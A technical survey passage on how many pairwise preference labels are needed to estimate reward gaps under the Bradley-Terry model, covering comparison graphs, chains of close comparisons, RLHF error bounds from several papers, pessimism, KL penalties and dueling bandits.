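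When a question has a single correct solution, there may be no chain of close comparisons between right and wrong answers. If every answer to a prompt is clearly right or clearly wrong, the rewards form two clusters, and any chain from one cluster to the other includes at least one very large gap. A partly correct answer might divide that gap into smaller ones, if raters reliably prefer it to the wrong answers and sometimes prefer it to the right ones. A dataset with only one comparison per prompt cannot contain a chain within a prompt.

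Chains also depend more heavily on the Bradley-Terry model. A direct comparison estimates the log-odds of A beating E whatever the shape of the choice curve, but adding up log-odds along a chain gives the right total only if that curve is a sigmoid. Suppose that each answer in the chain A, B, C, D, E beats the next 92.4 per cent of the time, which is a gap of 2.5 under the sigmoid. The chain then estimates log-odds of 10 for A against E. If the noise in raters' judgements is normally distributed, the true log-odds are about 19, and if it follows a Cauchy distribution, they are about 3.9. Adding labels to the chain would not reveal the error, and checking it with direct comparisons could take the huge number of labels that the chain was meant to avoid. A test that needs fewer labels is to skip one link, by comparing A with C and seeing whether the log-odds are close to 5.

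Labelling mistakes, however, distort chains much less than direct comparisons. If 1 per cent of labels flip and the developer ignores this, a direct comparison estimates the gap of 10 as 4.6 in the limit of many labels, whereas the four-link chain estimates it as 9.5. If 5 per cent flip, the estimates are 2.9 and 8.0. The lower-reward item in each link often wins even without mistakes, so a few flipped labels don't change the win rates much.

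### The comparison graph

With many items, the developer usually wants all the rewards, not just one gap. Shah and colleagues analyse this problem for $m$ items with one fixed reward each. Before seeing any labels, the developer decides which pairs to compare and how often. The rewards sum to zero, which fixes the arbitrary constant, and each lies between $-B$ and $B$. With the noise scale set to 1, the largest possible gap is $R = 2B$.

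The choice of pairs forms a graph, with items as points and a line between every two items that the developer compares. Its Laplacian $L$ is an $m \times m$ matrix. The diagonal entry for an item is the share of labels that involve it, and the entry for two different items is minus the share of labels on that pair. If $v$ lists the errors in the estimated rewards, then

$$v^{\top} L\, v = \sum_{\text{pairs } (j,k)} (\text{share of labels on } j,k)\,(v_j - v_k)^2 ,$$

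which is the mean squared error in the gaps that the developer actually compared. Shah and colleagues bound this error and also the ordinary sum of squared errors in the rewards, $\lVert v\rVert^2$. The second of these depends on how well the graph connects the items, which they measure with the second-smallest eigenvalue of the Laplacian, $\lambda_2$. It is zero if the graph falls into separate pieces, since no label then says anything about the gap between the pieces.

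For the worst possible rewards within the allowed range, the bounds have the form

$$\frac{c_1}{\zeta}\,\frac{m}{n} \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[v^{\top} L\, v\big] \;\le\; c_2\,\frac{\zeta^2}{\gamma^2}\,\frac{m}{n}, \qquad\quad \mathbb{E}\,\lVert v\rVert^2 \;\le\; c_3\,\frac{\zeta^2}{\gamma^2}\,\frac{m}{\lambda_2\, n}.$$

The lower bound applies to every estimator once $n$ is large enough, and the upper bounds apply to maximum likelihood within the allowed range. The values $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ are constants, while ζ and γ depend on the choice curve and on $R$. A further lower bound shows that no graph can make $\lVert v\rVert^2$ grow more slowly than $m^2/n$.

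Several graphs achieve this rate, including the complete graph, which compares every pair, and the star, which compares every item with one central item. Expanders, sparse graphs in which every group of items has many links to the rest, also achieve it, with far fewer distinct pairs than the complete graph. A path, in which each item is compared only with its neighbours in some order, has a larger error, bounded between $m^3/n$ and $m^4/n$. Shah and colleagues conjecture that the true rate for any graph is the sum of the inverses of the Laplacian's non-zero eigenvalues, divided by $n$, which would give $m^3/n$ for the path. Lee and Courtade, in *Minimax Bounds for Generalized Pairwise Comparisons*, improve the earlier lower bounds and confirm one direction of the conjecture.

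### What "sharp" leaves out

The title of the paper promises sharp bounds, but this does not cover the size of the rewards. Shah and colleagues state that they treat $B$, ζ and γ as fixed, because in practice these don't usually depend on the number of items or labels. The two constants are

$$\zeta = \frac{\max F'}{F(R)\,(1-F(R))}, \qquad \gamma = \min_{|t| \le R}\; -\frac{d^2}{dt^2}\log F(t),$$

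where $F$ is the choice curve. For the sigmoid these work out as $\zeta = \kappa/4$ and $\gamma = 1/\kappa$, where κ is the curvature constant at the largest gap. The factor in the upper bounds is therefore $\kappa^4/16$, which grows like $e^{4R}$, and the factor in the lower bound is $4/\kappa$, which shrinks like $e^{-R}$. The paper gives values of 1.43 for ζ and 0.25 for γ when $B = 1$, but its own definitions give 2.38 and 0.105. The upper factor is then about 514 at a largest gap of only 2. At a largest gap of 10 it is about $1.5 \times 10^{16}$, which makes the bound useless as a guide to how many labels to collect. (The 2015 version prints ζ/γ in its bounds on the expected error, but its proof gives the squared ratio, as does the 2016 journal version.)

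Most of this growth comes from one step of the proof in Shah and colleagues' appendix. That step uses the ratio $F'/(F(1-F))$ to bound how much a single label can affect the estimate. It divides the largest possible numerator by the smallest possible denominator, which gives ζ. For the sigmoid, $F' = F(1-F)$ at every gap, so the ratio is exactly 1. Using 1 in place of ζ removes $\zeta^2$ from the upper bounds and leaves $\kappa^2$, or about $e^{2R}$.

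Fisher information gives a tighter answer for large samples. The information matrix for all the rewards is $n$ times a Laplacian in which each pair's share of the labels is multiplied by $p(1-p)$. This factor lies between $1/\kappa$ and $1/4$, so the error of maximum likelihood satisfies

$$\frac{4(m-1)}{n} \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[v^{\top} L\, v\big] \;\le\; \frac{\kappa\,(m-1)}{n}.$$

The error reaches the upper limit when every compared pair has the largest gap, as in a star whose centre lies $R$ below all the other items. The worst-case error therefore grows exponentially, but like $e^{R}$ rather than $e^{4R}$. The lower bound is also loose, because a wider range of rewards includes every possibility in a narrower one, so the worst-case error can't shrink as $R$ grows.

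The κ in this formula only has to cover the pairs that the developer compares. Chains work because κ stays small if all of those pairs are close in reward, even when the best and worst items are very far apart.

### Stars and chains

Whether a star or a path is better for a given set of items depends on how their rewards are spread. The advice to prefer a star comes from a ranking of graphs that holds $R$ fixed while the number of items grows, so it does not conflict with the chain calculation. For 21 items with the labels split equally over 20 pairs, the table gives the variance of an estimated gap, averaged over all 210 pairs of items and multiplied by $n$.

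| Graph | All rewards equal | Rewards evenly spaced from 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Path in order of reward | 587 | 624 |
| Star around the middle item | 152 | 1,510 |
| Star around the weakest item | 152 | 107,000 |

When the items are equally good, the star is about four times better than the path, because at most two links separate any two of its items. When the rewards range from 0 to 10, the path is more than twice as good as a star centered on the middle item, and about 170 times as good as one centered on the weakest. A path in random order would lose this advantage, because many of its links would join items with very different rewards.

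The experiments by Shah and colleagues support their ranking of graphs, but do not test large gaps. In their simulations $B$ and the noise scale are both 1, so no gap is larger than 2 standard deviations of the noise. They also ran three experiments on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk, with 140 workers each, about the areas of circles, the ages of people in photographs and the distances between cities. The complete graph did best and the path worst. Their theory doesn't cover errors in the choice model, and they note that such errors can make real results differ from the theory's predictions.

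### Inferring a third pair through a common opponent

The star around the weakest item fails because it compares every other item only with one that almost always loses. Suppose that A beats C 99.97 per cent of the time, a reward gap of 8, and B beats C 99.75 per cent of the time, a gap of 6. These win rates are nearly the same, but A would beat B 88 per cent of the time in a direct comparison.

Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, study this kind of inference. If $p_{AC}$ is the probability that A beats C, and $p_{CB}$ the probability that C beats B, the Bradley-Terry model implies

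$$p_{AB} = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{(1-p_{AC})(1-p_{CB})}{p_{AC}\;p_{CB}}}.$$

In other words, the odds multiply. A's odds against B equal its odds against C times C's odds against B. The sensitivity of the result to the first probability is

$$\frac{\partial p_{AB}}{\partial p_{AC}} = \frac{p_{CB}\,(1-p_{CB})}{\big(p_{AC} + p_{CB} - 2\,p_{AC}\,p_{CB} - 1\big)^2}.$$

This equals the slope of the sigmoid at the gap between A and B, divided by its slope at the gap between A and C. In the example, this ratio is about 313. If a model estimates A's win rate against C as 99.90 per cent instead of 99.97, its predicted win rate for A against B falls from 88 to 71 per cent. If it estimates 99.75 per cent, the prediction falls to 50 per cent.

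To reach a standard error of 0.5, comparing A with B directly takes 38 labels, while going through C takes about 27,000 if the labels are split equally between the two comparisons, or 22,000 with the best split. Going through a third answer helps when its reward lies between those of the other two and hurts when it is far from both. The choice of opponent therefore also matters in online training, where the opponent can improve along with the policy.

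Xu and Kankanhalli give an example with less extreme numbers. In the training data, A beats C 99 per cent of the time and C beats B 2 per cent of the time. Two models learn the second probability exactly, but one learns 99.99 per cent for the first and the other learns 98.01, so each is off by about one percentage point. By the formula, the first model predicts that A beats B 99.5 per cent of the time (the paper prints 96), and the second predicts 50 per cent. Both models would look accurate if tested on the original pairs.

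Xu and Kankanhalli also prove that the sensitivity can be arbitrarily large for any smooth, strictly increasing and symmetric choice curve, not just the sigmoid, because a curve that levels off at 0 and 1 must become flat there. By their formula, the sensitivity exceeds 2 for about 7 per cent of all possible combinations of the two probabilities, and exceeds 10 for about 0.3 per cent. They consider these regions large enough to matter. But the percentages treat all probabilities as equally likely, so they understate the problem for datasets full of easy comparisons and overstate it for datasets of close ones.

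### Choosing pairs as labels arrive

A developer who doesn't know the rewards can't plan a chain in advance, but can look for one while collecting labels. Finding the answers' rough positions takes only a few labels. If 20 labels on a pair all agree, the two answers are probably too far apart to make a good link, and if the labels split evenly, the answers are too close. A pair is about right if two or three of the 20 labels go against the majority. The developer can then use most of the labels on the good links.

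Chess ratings also rely on chains of close comparisons. On the Elo scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, so a reward gap of 10 corresponds to about 1,740 points, roughly the distance from a strong grandmaster to a beginner. The two hardly ever play each other, but they can be rated on one scale because most people play opponents near their own level and the groups overlap. Adaptive tests similarly choose each question to suit the ability suggested by earlier answers. If the difficulty of every question is already known, the most informative one is the one the person has an even chance of getting right, where $p(1-p)$ is largest. Links of 2.4 are best only when the comparisons also have to span a larger gap.

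Research on adaptive comparisons has mostly aimed at finding rankings. *Optimal Top-k Identification from Pairwise Comparisons* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) presents an algorithm that finds the best $k$ of a set of items with error probability at most δ, using as few comparisons as possible. One of the paper's examples is choosing a shortlist of language models from a public leaderboard. After each label, the algorithm refits the rewards by maximum likelihood. It then favors the comparisons that best separate the current top $k$ from the rest, concentrating on the pairs across that boundary that are hardest to tell apart. It also spreads a small and shrinking share of labels over all pairs, in case the early estimates are wrong. The algorithm stops when every ranking with a different top $k$ fits the labels much worse than the current one.

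As the error probability δ becomes very small, the expected number of comparisons approaches the theoretical minimum, $\log(1/\delta)/\Gamma^*$. $\Gamma^*$ is the information each label provides against the most plausible wrong answer when the pairs are chosen optimally. With two items, this information rises with the gap between them and levels off at $\log 2$, or 0.69. For an error probability of 1 per cent and a gap of 10, the formula gives about seven labels, compared with 88,000 for measuring the gap. The number of labels needed to find the top items therefore doesn't grow exponentially with the gap, because finding them requires only the order.

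Goldberger and Rudi tested the algorithm on simulated items with rewards drawn at random between −5 and 5, so the largest gap could be almost 10. The algorithm needed fewer comparisons than three earlier methods at an error probability of 1 per cent, and every method found the right items in all 100 runs. One of the earlier methods, SEEKS, compares items with a pivot near the boundary and drops those that are clearly above or below it. SEEKS is provably close to optimal when all rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the noise is normally distributed, but it may be further from optimal outside those conditions.

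The new algorithm did less well on items spaced 0.1 apart, where adding items also widens the range of rewards. It needed more comparisons as the number of items grew, while SEEKS did not. Goldberger and Rudi attribute this to their stopping rule, which requires more evidence as the sum of the squared rewards grows. That sum is about 833 for 100 items with this spacing. The extra evidence required becomes negligible only when δ is very small. At moderate values of δ, it can make even a version that knows the best choice of pairs slower than the earlier methods.

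The proof that the estimates converge also depends on the size of the rewards, because the bound on the error in the fitted rewards is proportional to κ. This term disappears from the final result because the theorem takes the limit as δ goes to zero, where the confirmation stage takes far longer than the initial estimation. For a fixed δ and a large range of rewards, the theorem does not give the length of the initial stage.

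## A reward model fitted to a fixed dataset

Developers often have to use a dataset that someone else collected, so they can't choose pairs that form chains. A reward model also computes every reward from features that many answers share, so a label on one pair changes the estimated reward gaps in other pairs. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves an error bound for this setting that several later papers build on. The bound grows like $e^{R}$, but in large samples the error of maximum likelihood grows only like $e^{R/2}$.

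### Linear rewards and the error bound

Zhu and colleagues assume that both the learned reward and the true reward are weighted sums of $d$ features, $r_\theta(x,y) = \theta^\top \phi(x,y)$. In a language model, the feature vector φ comes from the pre-trained network without its last layer, and training adjusts only the weights θ of a new last layer. This is a simplification, because the InstructGPT developers also trained the other layers. Zhu and colleagues also assume that every feature vector has norm at most $L$, that the weight vector has norm at most $B$, and that raters follow the Bradley-Terry model.

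For the $i$-th pair, let $z_i$ be the difference between the feature vectors of the two answers. The reward gap is $\theta^\top z_i$, and $z_i$ is at most $2L$ long, so the largest possible gap is $R = 2LB$. The matrix

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i z_i^\top$$

records which feature differences the dataset contains. If $v$ is the error in the fitted weights, then $\lVert v\rVert_\Sigma^2 = v^\top \Sigma\, v$ is the mean squared error in the gaps of the compared pairs. Shah and colleagues bound the same quantity in the special case where every item has a feature of its own.

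With probability at least $1-\delta$, the maximum likelihood estimate $\hat\theta$ satisfies

$$\lVert \hat\theta - \theta^* \rVert_{\Sigma + \lambda I} \;\le\; C\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n} + \lambda B^2}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1}{2 + e^{R} + e^{-R}} = \frac{1}{\kappa}.$$

Here $C$ is an unspecified constant, and $\lambda$ is a small number that makes the norm count errors in directions the dataset doesn't cover. If the dataset covers every direction, $\lambda$ can be zero, and the error is at most $\kappa$ times $C\sqrt{(d+\log(1/\delta))/n}$.

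(The lemma prints $LB$ where the proof gives $2LB$. With the printed constant the bound would grow like $e^{R/2}$, which happens to be the correct rate for large samples, but the proof does not establish it.)

### How the smallest slope enters the proof

The proof compares the loss at the fitted weights with the loss at the true weights. The second derivatives of the average logistic loss ℓ form the matrix

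$$\nabla^2 \ell(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sigma'(\theta^\top z_i)\; z_i z_i^\top ,$$

in which each pair counts in proportion to the sigmoid's slope at its gap. Replacing every slope with the smallest one allowed, γ, gives a lower limit on how steeply the loss rises around the true weights:

$$\ell(\theta^* + v) \;\ge\; \ell(\theta^*) + \nabla\ell(\theta^*)^\top v + \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert v\rVert_\Sigma^2 .$$

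This property is called strong convexity, and only this step uses γ. When γ is large, the loss curves steeply, so weights far from the true ones fit the data noticeably worse, but the loss may be almost flat when γ is tiny.

The fitted weights minimise the loss, so their loss is no higher than that of the true weights. Setting $v = \hat\theta - \theta^*$ and λ to zero, this gives

$$\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert v\rVert_\Sigma^2 \;\le\; -\nabla\ell(\theta^*)^\top v \;\le\; \lVert\nabla\ell(\theta^*)\rVert_{\Sigma^{-1}}\,\lVert v\rVert_\Sigma \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \lVert v\rVert_\Sigma \;\le\; \frac{2}{\gamma}\,\lVert\nabla\ell(\theta^*)\rVert_{\Sigma^{-1}} .$$

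It remains to bound the gradient at the true weights, which is

$$\nabla\ell(\theta^*) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - p_i)\,z_i .$$

Each term $y_i - p_i$, the label minus its probability, has mean zero and absolute value at most 1. By a standard concentration inequality, the squared norm of the gradient is therefore at most a constant times $(d+\log(1/\delta))/n$, with probability $1-\delta$. Multiplying the norm by $2/\gamma$ gives the bound.

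A loose step makes Shah and colleagues' bound on the squared error grow like $e^{4R}$. Zhu and colleagues avoid that step by limiting each label's effect to 1, so their bound grows like $e^{2R}$.

### Why the bound grows faster than the error

At a large gap, $y_i - p_i$ can still be close to 1 in size, but only in the rare event of an upset. Its variance is $p_i(1-p_i)$. If every compared pair has gap $R$, this variance equals γ, so the squared gradient norm is about $\gamma d/n$ instead of $d/n$. The error is then about

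$$\frac{1}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\gamma d}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{\kappa d}{n}},$$

which grows like $e^{R/2}$. The proof takes account of the flatness of the loss at large gaps, but not of the lack of noise in the labels there, which partly makes up for it.

The next table shows the effect on the number of labels, for one feature and a root-mean-square error of 0.5 in the gaps. The last column sets the constant $C$ to 1 and ignores the logarithm.

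| Largest gap R | Large-sample formula | Bound of Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 103 |
| 3 | 89 | 1,960 |
| 5 | 602 | 90,500 |
| 10 | 88,000 | 1.9 billion |

A mixture of close and distant pairs complicates the argument, because close pairs have noisy labels and distant pairs have a flat loss. The two effects can be matched pair by pair by measuring the error with a different norm, which uses the Fisher information of each pair:

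$$H = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(1-p_i)\,z_i z_i^\top, \qquad \lVert v\rVert_H^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(1-p_i)\,(v^\top z_i)^2 .$$

The matrix $H$ is the curvature of the loss at the true weights, and $H/n$ is the covariance of the gradient. In large samples the covariance of $\hat\theta$ is therefore about $H^{-1}/n$, so $\lVert\hat\theta-\theta^*\rVert_H^2$ averages about $d/n$, however large the rewards are. This norm gives little weight to errors in saturated gaps. Its square is close to twice the average KL divergence between the true and fitted win probabilities, and large gaps do not make those probabilities harder to estimate.

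The exponential factor returns when the developer measures error in the reward gaps themselves. Each $p_i(1-p_i)$ is at least $1/\kappa$, so $\lVert v\rVert_\Sigma^2$ is at most $\kappa\lVert v\rVert_H^2$, or about $\kappa d/n$. No estimator can avoid this factor in the worst case. If the dataset consists of $d$ unrelated pairs with gaps near $R$, each pair needs on the order of $e^{R}$ labels to estimate its gap. The worst-case error must therefore grow like $e^{R/2}$, and the remaining factor of $e^{R/2}$ in the bound comes from the proof.

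For many datasets, even the factor $\sqrt{\kappa}$ overstates the error. Suppose that answers A, B and C have rewards 8, 7 and 0, and the dataset has 10,000 labels on A against B and 10,000 on B against C. The standard error is about 0.02 for the gap between A and B and 0.33 for the gap between B and C. With the constant $C$ set to 1, the bound on the root-mean-square error is about 37, more than four times the range of rewards.

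The large-sample result needs a dataset with enough upsets. Sharpening the inequality that Zhu and colleagues use would not be sufficient, because it would still treat the noise as roughly normal. At a gap of 10, the smallest variance such an inequality can use for a label is 0.05, while the true variance is 0.000045. An inequality that uses the true variance has an extra term for rare, large surprises, and this term is negligible only when $n$ is large compared with κ. With fewer labels, the error stays finite largely because of the limit $B$ on the weights.

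Zhu and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the reward that any policy learned from the dataset must lose, and describe their method as optimal up to constant factors, but they count γ among the constants. In the proof's construction, rewards differ by less than 0.2 between answers, so every label is nearly a coin flip and the result can't show how the difficulty grows with $R$.

### Pessimism and coverage

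A policy trained to maximise the fitted reward tends to pick answers whose rewards are overestimated. Zhu and colleagues give an example with four answers whose true rewards are −0.9, −1, 0 and 0.1. The dataset has many comparisons between the two bad answers, but only one between a bad answer and the third answer. The bad answer wins that comparison with probability 0.27. When it does, the fitted reward model ranks the bad answers above the good ones, and the policy loses at least one point of reward. The expected loss stays above 0.1 no matter how many labels the dataset has for the first pair. The largest gap between true rewards is only 1.1, so saturation is not the cause.

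Their remedy is pessimism. The developer forms the set of all weights within the error bound of the estimate, works out the lowest expected reward that each policy could have under any of them, and chooses the policy for which this is highest. For a policy π the lowest value is

$$\hat J(\pi) = \hat\theta^\top u_\pi \;-\; f\cdot\lVert (\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1/2}\,u_\pi\rVert, \qquad u_\pi = \mathbb{E}\big[\phi(x,\pi(x))\big] - u_0 ,$$

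where $f$ is the error bound and $u_0$ is the feature vector of some baseline. The baseline is necessary because comparisons only identify differences in reward. A typical feature vector in the dataset is a good choice. In the example with four answers, pessimism heavily penalises the two bad answers, because their rewards depend on the weight that only one label measures.

The pessimistic policy earns at most about $2f\lVert(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1/2}u_{\pi^*}\rVert$ less reward than the best policy, $\pi^*$. The norm measures coverage, which is how much information the dataset contains about the best policy relative to the baseline. If every answer has its own feature and the dataset links the best answer to the baseline in only one label out of 100, the norm is 10. The dataset needs to cover only the best policy, not every policy the developer might consider.

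Large gaps affect both factors. With 1,000 features, 100,000 labels and a largest gap of 5, $f$ is about 15 if $C$ is 1, which is three times the largest gap. A developer who used this penalty would mostly choose whatever the dataset covers best and almost ignore the labels. The large-sample error, $\sqrt{\kappa d/n}$, is only 1.2 in the same example. Replacing Σ with $H$ improves the penalty further, because $H$ accounts for how informative the labels are. With $H$, 1,000 labels at a gap of 5 count the same as 34 labels at a gap of 1 for measuring the size of a gap.

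The penalty is also symmetric, even though the uncertainty about a saturated gap is mostly about how large it is above some minimum. A hundred unanimous labels make a gap below 3.5 implausible but leave 8 and 15 about equally plausible. Weights based directly on the likelihood would keep that lower limit.

Zhu and colleagues note that their algorithm may be impractical for neural networks, and suggest that the usual penalty for leaving the reference policy serves a similar purpose. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* supports this by proving that, if the dataset covers the best policy and there is a KL penalty, a policy based directly on the estimated rewards needs a number of labels proportional to $1/\varepsilon$ to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best value. Earlier methods achieved the same rate with pessimism.

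The proof works because the KL penalty keeps the best policy within a fixed ratio of the reference policy, at most $e^{1/\beta}$ for rewards between 0 and 1. If the largest reward gap is $R$, the limit becomes $e^{R/\beta}$, which is about 22,000 when $R$ is 5 and $\beta$ is 0.5. The answers the best policy produces most often may be that many times rarer in a dataset drawn from the reference policy. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) cites worst-case proofs that any learner starting from the reference policy needs a number of samples exponential in $1/\beta$, and adds a lower bound in terms of coverage for every purely offline method. This exponential arises because the reference policy rarely produces the best answers, so exact reward scores would not remove it.

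### When a badly measured gap changes the policy

If the reward model ranks two answers correctly but misestimates a large gap between their rewards, a policy that always picks the highest reward still chooses correctly between them. The error leads to mistakes when the reward model adds that gap to others.

Suppose that being correct is worth 8 points of reward, while a friendly tone, good formatting and extra detail are worth 2 points each. For each feature, the dataset has 100 comparisons between answers that differ only in that feature. This is enough data to estimate the values of the three style features reasonably well, but there is a 97 per cent chance that the correct answer wins all 100 of its comparisons. If it does, Firth's correction estimates the value of correctness as 5.3. Raters would prefer a correct answer with none of the style features to a wrong answer with all three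 88 per cent of the time, but the reward model scores the wrong answer about 0.7 points higher. A policy that chooses the wrong answer as a result loses 2 points of true reward. Pessimism makes this mistake more likely because it uses the lowest plausible value for correctness, which is only about 3.5.

The size of a gap between rewards also matters when an action's outcome is uncertain. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 5, and a gamble gives 12 or 0 with equal probability. The gamble is worth 6 on average, but a learner that estimates the 12 as 8 will value it at 4 and turn it down. If raters always picked the better outcome, their labels would contain no information about the sizes of the gaps. Wang, Liu and Jin prove in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) that the best policy can then be impossible to identify.

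With a KL penalty, the effect of an error depends on the reference policy. The value that a policy π loses is $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. If there are two answers and the best policy gives the better one with probability $q$, a small error in the estimated gap costs about

$$\frac{q(1-q)}{2\beta}\,(\hat\Delta-\Delta)^2 .$$

The squared error averages $\kappa/n$, where κ is now the constant at the gap Δ. If β is 1 and the reference policy gives both answers equally often, then $q(1-q)$ equals $1/\kappa$, so the expected loss is $1/(2n)$ for any gap. The policy is so close to certain that an error in the gap hardly affects the policy's choices.

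This no longer holds if the reference policy rarely gives the better answer, because the best policy may then give the two answers about equally often even though raters clearly prefer one. At $q = 1/2$ the expected loss is $\kappa/(8\beta n)$, which again grows exponentially with the size of the reward. In the earlier example, where β is 0.5 and the reference policy gives the better answer once in a million times, mistaking a gap of 8 for one of 5 leads to a loss of 1.07 points. If the reference policy gives both answers equally often, the same mistake leads to a loss of about 0.0001 points.

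### Later bounds and their dependence on R

*A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025, a different group from the one that proposed preference-based exploration) gives an error bound that goes to zero as the dataset grows, for both linear and non-linear rewards, provided that the dataset covers every direction in which the weights can vary. The earlier bound from Zhu and colleagues contains the term $\lambda B^2$, which does not shrink with more labels if λ is fixed. For non-linear rewards it has a further constant term that remains even at $\lambda = 0$. The improvement is small for linear rewards, because Zhu and colleagues already allow λ to be zero under the same coverage condition.

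The improvement does not extend to large rewards. The new bound for linear rewards still grows like $e^{R}$ because it divides by the smallest slope of the sigmoid. For non-linear rewards, the theorem also requires the limit $B$ on the parameters to be below a threshold. If the other constants are fixed, that threshold shrinks in proportion to the smallest slope, or roughly like $e^{-R}$. The theorem may therefore not apply to a neural network with large reward gaps.

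Chen and colleagues also use their theory to select comparisons that improve coverage of the least-covered direction. They tested this on a simulated running robot, using a reward network with 84 parameters and preferences assigned according to the simulator's reward. After 100 initial samples, the reward model predicted 73 per cent of preferences correctly. Adding 50 random samples raised this to 77 per cent, while adding 50 selected ones raised it to 96 per cent. However, their selection rule measures differences in features and does not account for the slope of the sigmoid. With human raters, it could favor pairs so different that the labels provide little information about the size of the difference in reward.

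*Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) compares RLHF with DPO. For RLHF, it adapts the result of Zhu and colleagues, with feature vectors no longer than 1 and weight vectors no longer than $F$. The lost reward is proportional to $2 + e^{2F} + e^{-2F}$, which is κ for $R = 2F$. For DPO, the corresponding term is proportional to $d_P/(\beta n)$, where $d_P$ is the number of policy features. $R$ does not appear in this term, but the theorem leaves out constants, and the paper restricts true rewards to between 0 and 1, so no two true rewards differ by more than 1. Without that restriction, the two-answer formula above implies that the omitted constant must grow like $e^{R}$ for some reference policies.

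The reduction by Wang and colleagues lets a reinforcement learning algorithm designed for numerical rewards learn from comparisons. Their interface keeps a set of reward functions that fit the labels so far. When the algorithm needs the reward of a trajectory (a sequence of states and actions), the interface returns a number if all the functions in the set roughly agree. Otherwise, raters compare the trajectory many times with one fixed trajectory, and the interface inverts the sigmoid to convert the win rate into the difference in reward between the two. The algorithm needs no more interaction with its environment than it would with true rewards, whatever the value of $R$. But the number of human comparisons is proportional to one over the square of the sigmoid's smallest slope, or $e^{2R}$. Using the variance of the labels in the analysis again halves the exponent, which reduces this factor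 to $e^R$.

The fixed trajectory comes from a random policy, so it is probably poor. Comparing every other trajectory with it has the same drawback as comparing every item with the weakest one, because the gaps in reward grow as the policy improves.

The next table restates every result as the growth in the number of labels needed for a given accuracy. Zhu and colleagues' ranking result applies to raters who put several answers in order, and they say their bound for it is probably loose.

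| Result | Growth in labels |
|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood in large samples | $e^{R}$ |
| Zhu and colleagues, pairs | $e^{2R}$ |
| Zhu and colleagues, full rankings | $e^{4R}$ |
| Chen and colleagues, linear rewards | $e^{2R}$ |
| Nika and colleagues, RLHF | $e^{2R}$ |
| Nika and colleagues, DPO | not stated |
| Wang and colleagues | $e^{2R}$ |

A similar factor can appear even with unlimited labels. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) study a form of online DPO whose loss approximates the true objective. Their bound on the approximation error contains one over the sigmoid's slope, where the slope is taken at the sum of $R$ and the current error in the gaps. They warn that training may converge badly or diverge when rewards are large or the current fit is poor.

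### How large the gaps are in real datasets

Agreement between raters gives a rough estimate of the reward gaps, but the conversion depends on what the percentage measures. If 75 per cent of raters choose the better answer, the gap is $\log 3$, or about 1.1. If two independent raters agree with each other 75 per cent of the time, the gap is about 1.8, because they also agree when both choose the worse answer. The table assumes that every pair has the same gap.

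| Percentage | Gap if this many raters choose the better answer | Gap if two raters agree this often |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 75% | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| 85% | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| 95% | 2.9 | 3.6 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 5.3 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 7.6 |

At a gap of 1.8, κ is about 8, so each label is about half as informative as a label on two answers with equal reward. The choice between $e^{R/2}$ and $e^{R}$ matters little here. In a dataset of such pairs, poor coverage is likely to be a bigger problem than saturation.

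Average agreement sets a minimum for $R$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if no two responses in a pair differed in reward by more than 1, two independent raters would agree at most 61 per cent of the time. InstructGPT's labellers agreed 73 per cent of the time, which implies that some of their pairs had gaps of 1.6 or more. Theorems that restrict rewards to between 0 and 1 therefore don't cover that dataset when rewards are in log-odds units.

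Average agreement between raters doesn't limit how large a reward gap can be, because a mixture of ties and obvious winners can produce the same average as moderate gaps on every pair. More labels per pair would help tell these cases apart. With ten raters and 75 per cent agreement, about 21 per cent of pairs would be unanimous if every gap were 1.8, compared with about 50 per cent if half the pairs were exact ties and half had gaps of 10. Most preference datasets have too few labels per pair for this test, and even ten unanimous labels only make a gap below about 1 implausible.

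Large gaps are most likely when a question has one correct answer and raters can recognise it. If they choose it over a wrong answer 999 times in 1,000, the gap is 6.9 and κ is about 1,000. Raters' occasional mistakes would hide any gap much larger than this. Developers can often check such answers automatically instead of estimating the gap from comparisons. The problem is harder to avoid when the reward model must weigh correctness alongside other qualities, as in the example with the polished wrong answer.

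Gaps can also become large when raters compare long sequences of actions, because the rewards of the steps add up. If one robot does half a point better than another at each of 20 steps, the total gap is 10. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) analyses such comparisons for total rewards between 0 and $H$, where $H$ is the number of steps. Its error bound includes separate constants for the comparison model over that range. The sigmoid's smallest slope there is about $e^{-H}$, so in the worst case the number of labels needed to measure a gap grows exponentially with the number of steps.

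## Choosing pairs while learning in dueling bandits

A learner that decides which options to compare next can avoid pairs whose outcome is almost certain. But if users see the options, every comparison with a poor one has a cost. The dueling bandit is a standard model of this trade-off. In each of $T$ rounds, the learner picks two options, $x_t$ and $x_t'$, and sees which one wins. The rewards themselves stay hidden, but the learner's regret depends on both of them:

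$$\text{Regret}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left( r(x^*) - \frac{r(x_t) + r(x_t')}{2} \right),$$

where $x^*$ is the best option. Showing the best option next to one that is 3 points worse costs 1.5 points. Showing the best option next to itself costs nothing, but the outcome is then a coin flip that carries no information. The learner therefore has to pay for what it learns, and a good algorithm pays less and less per round.

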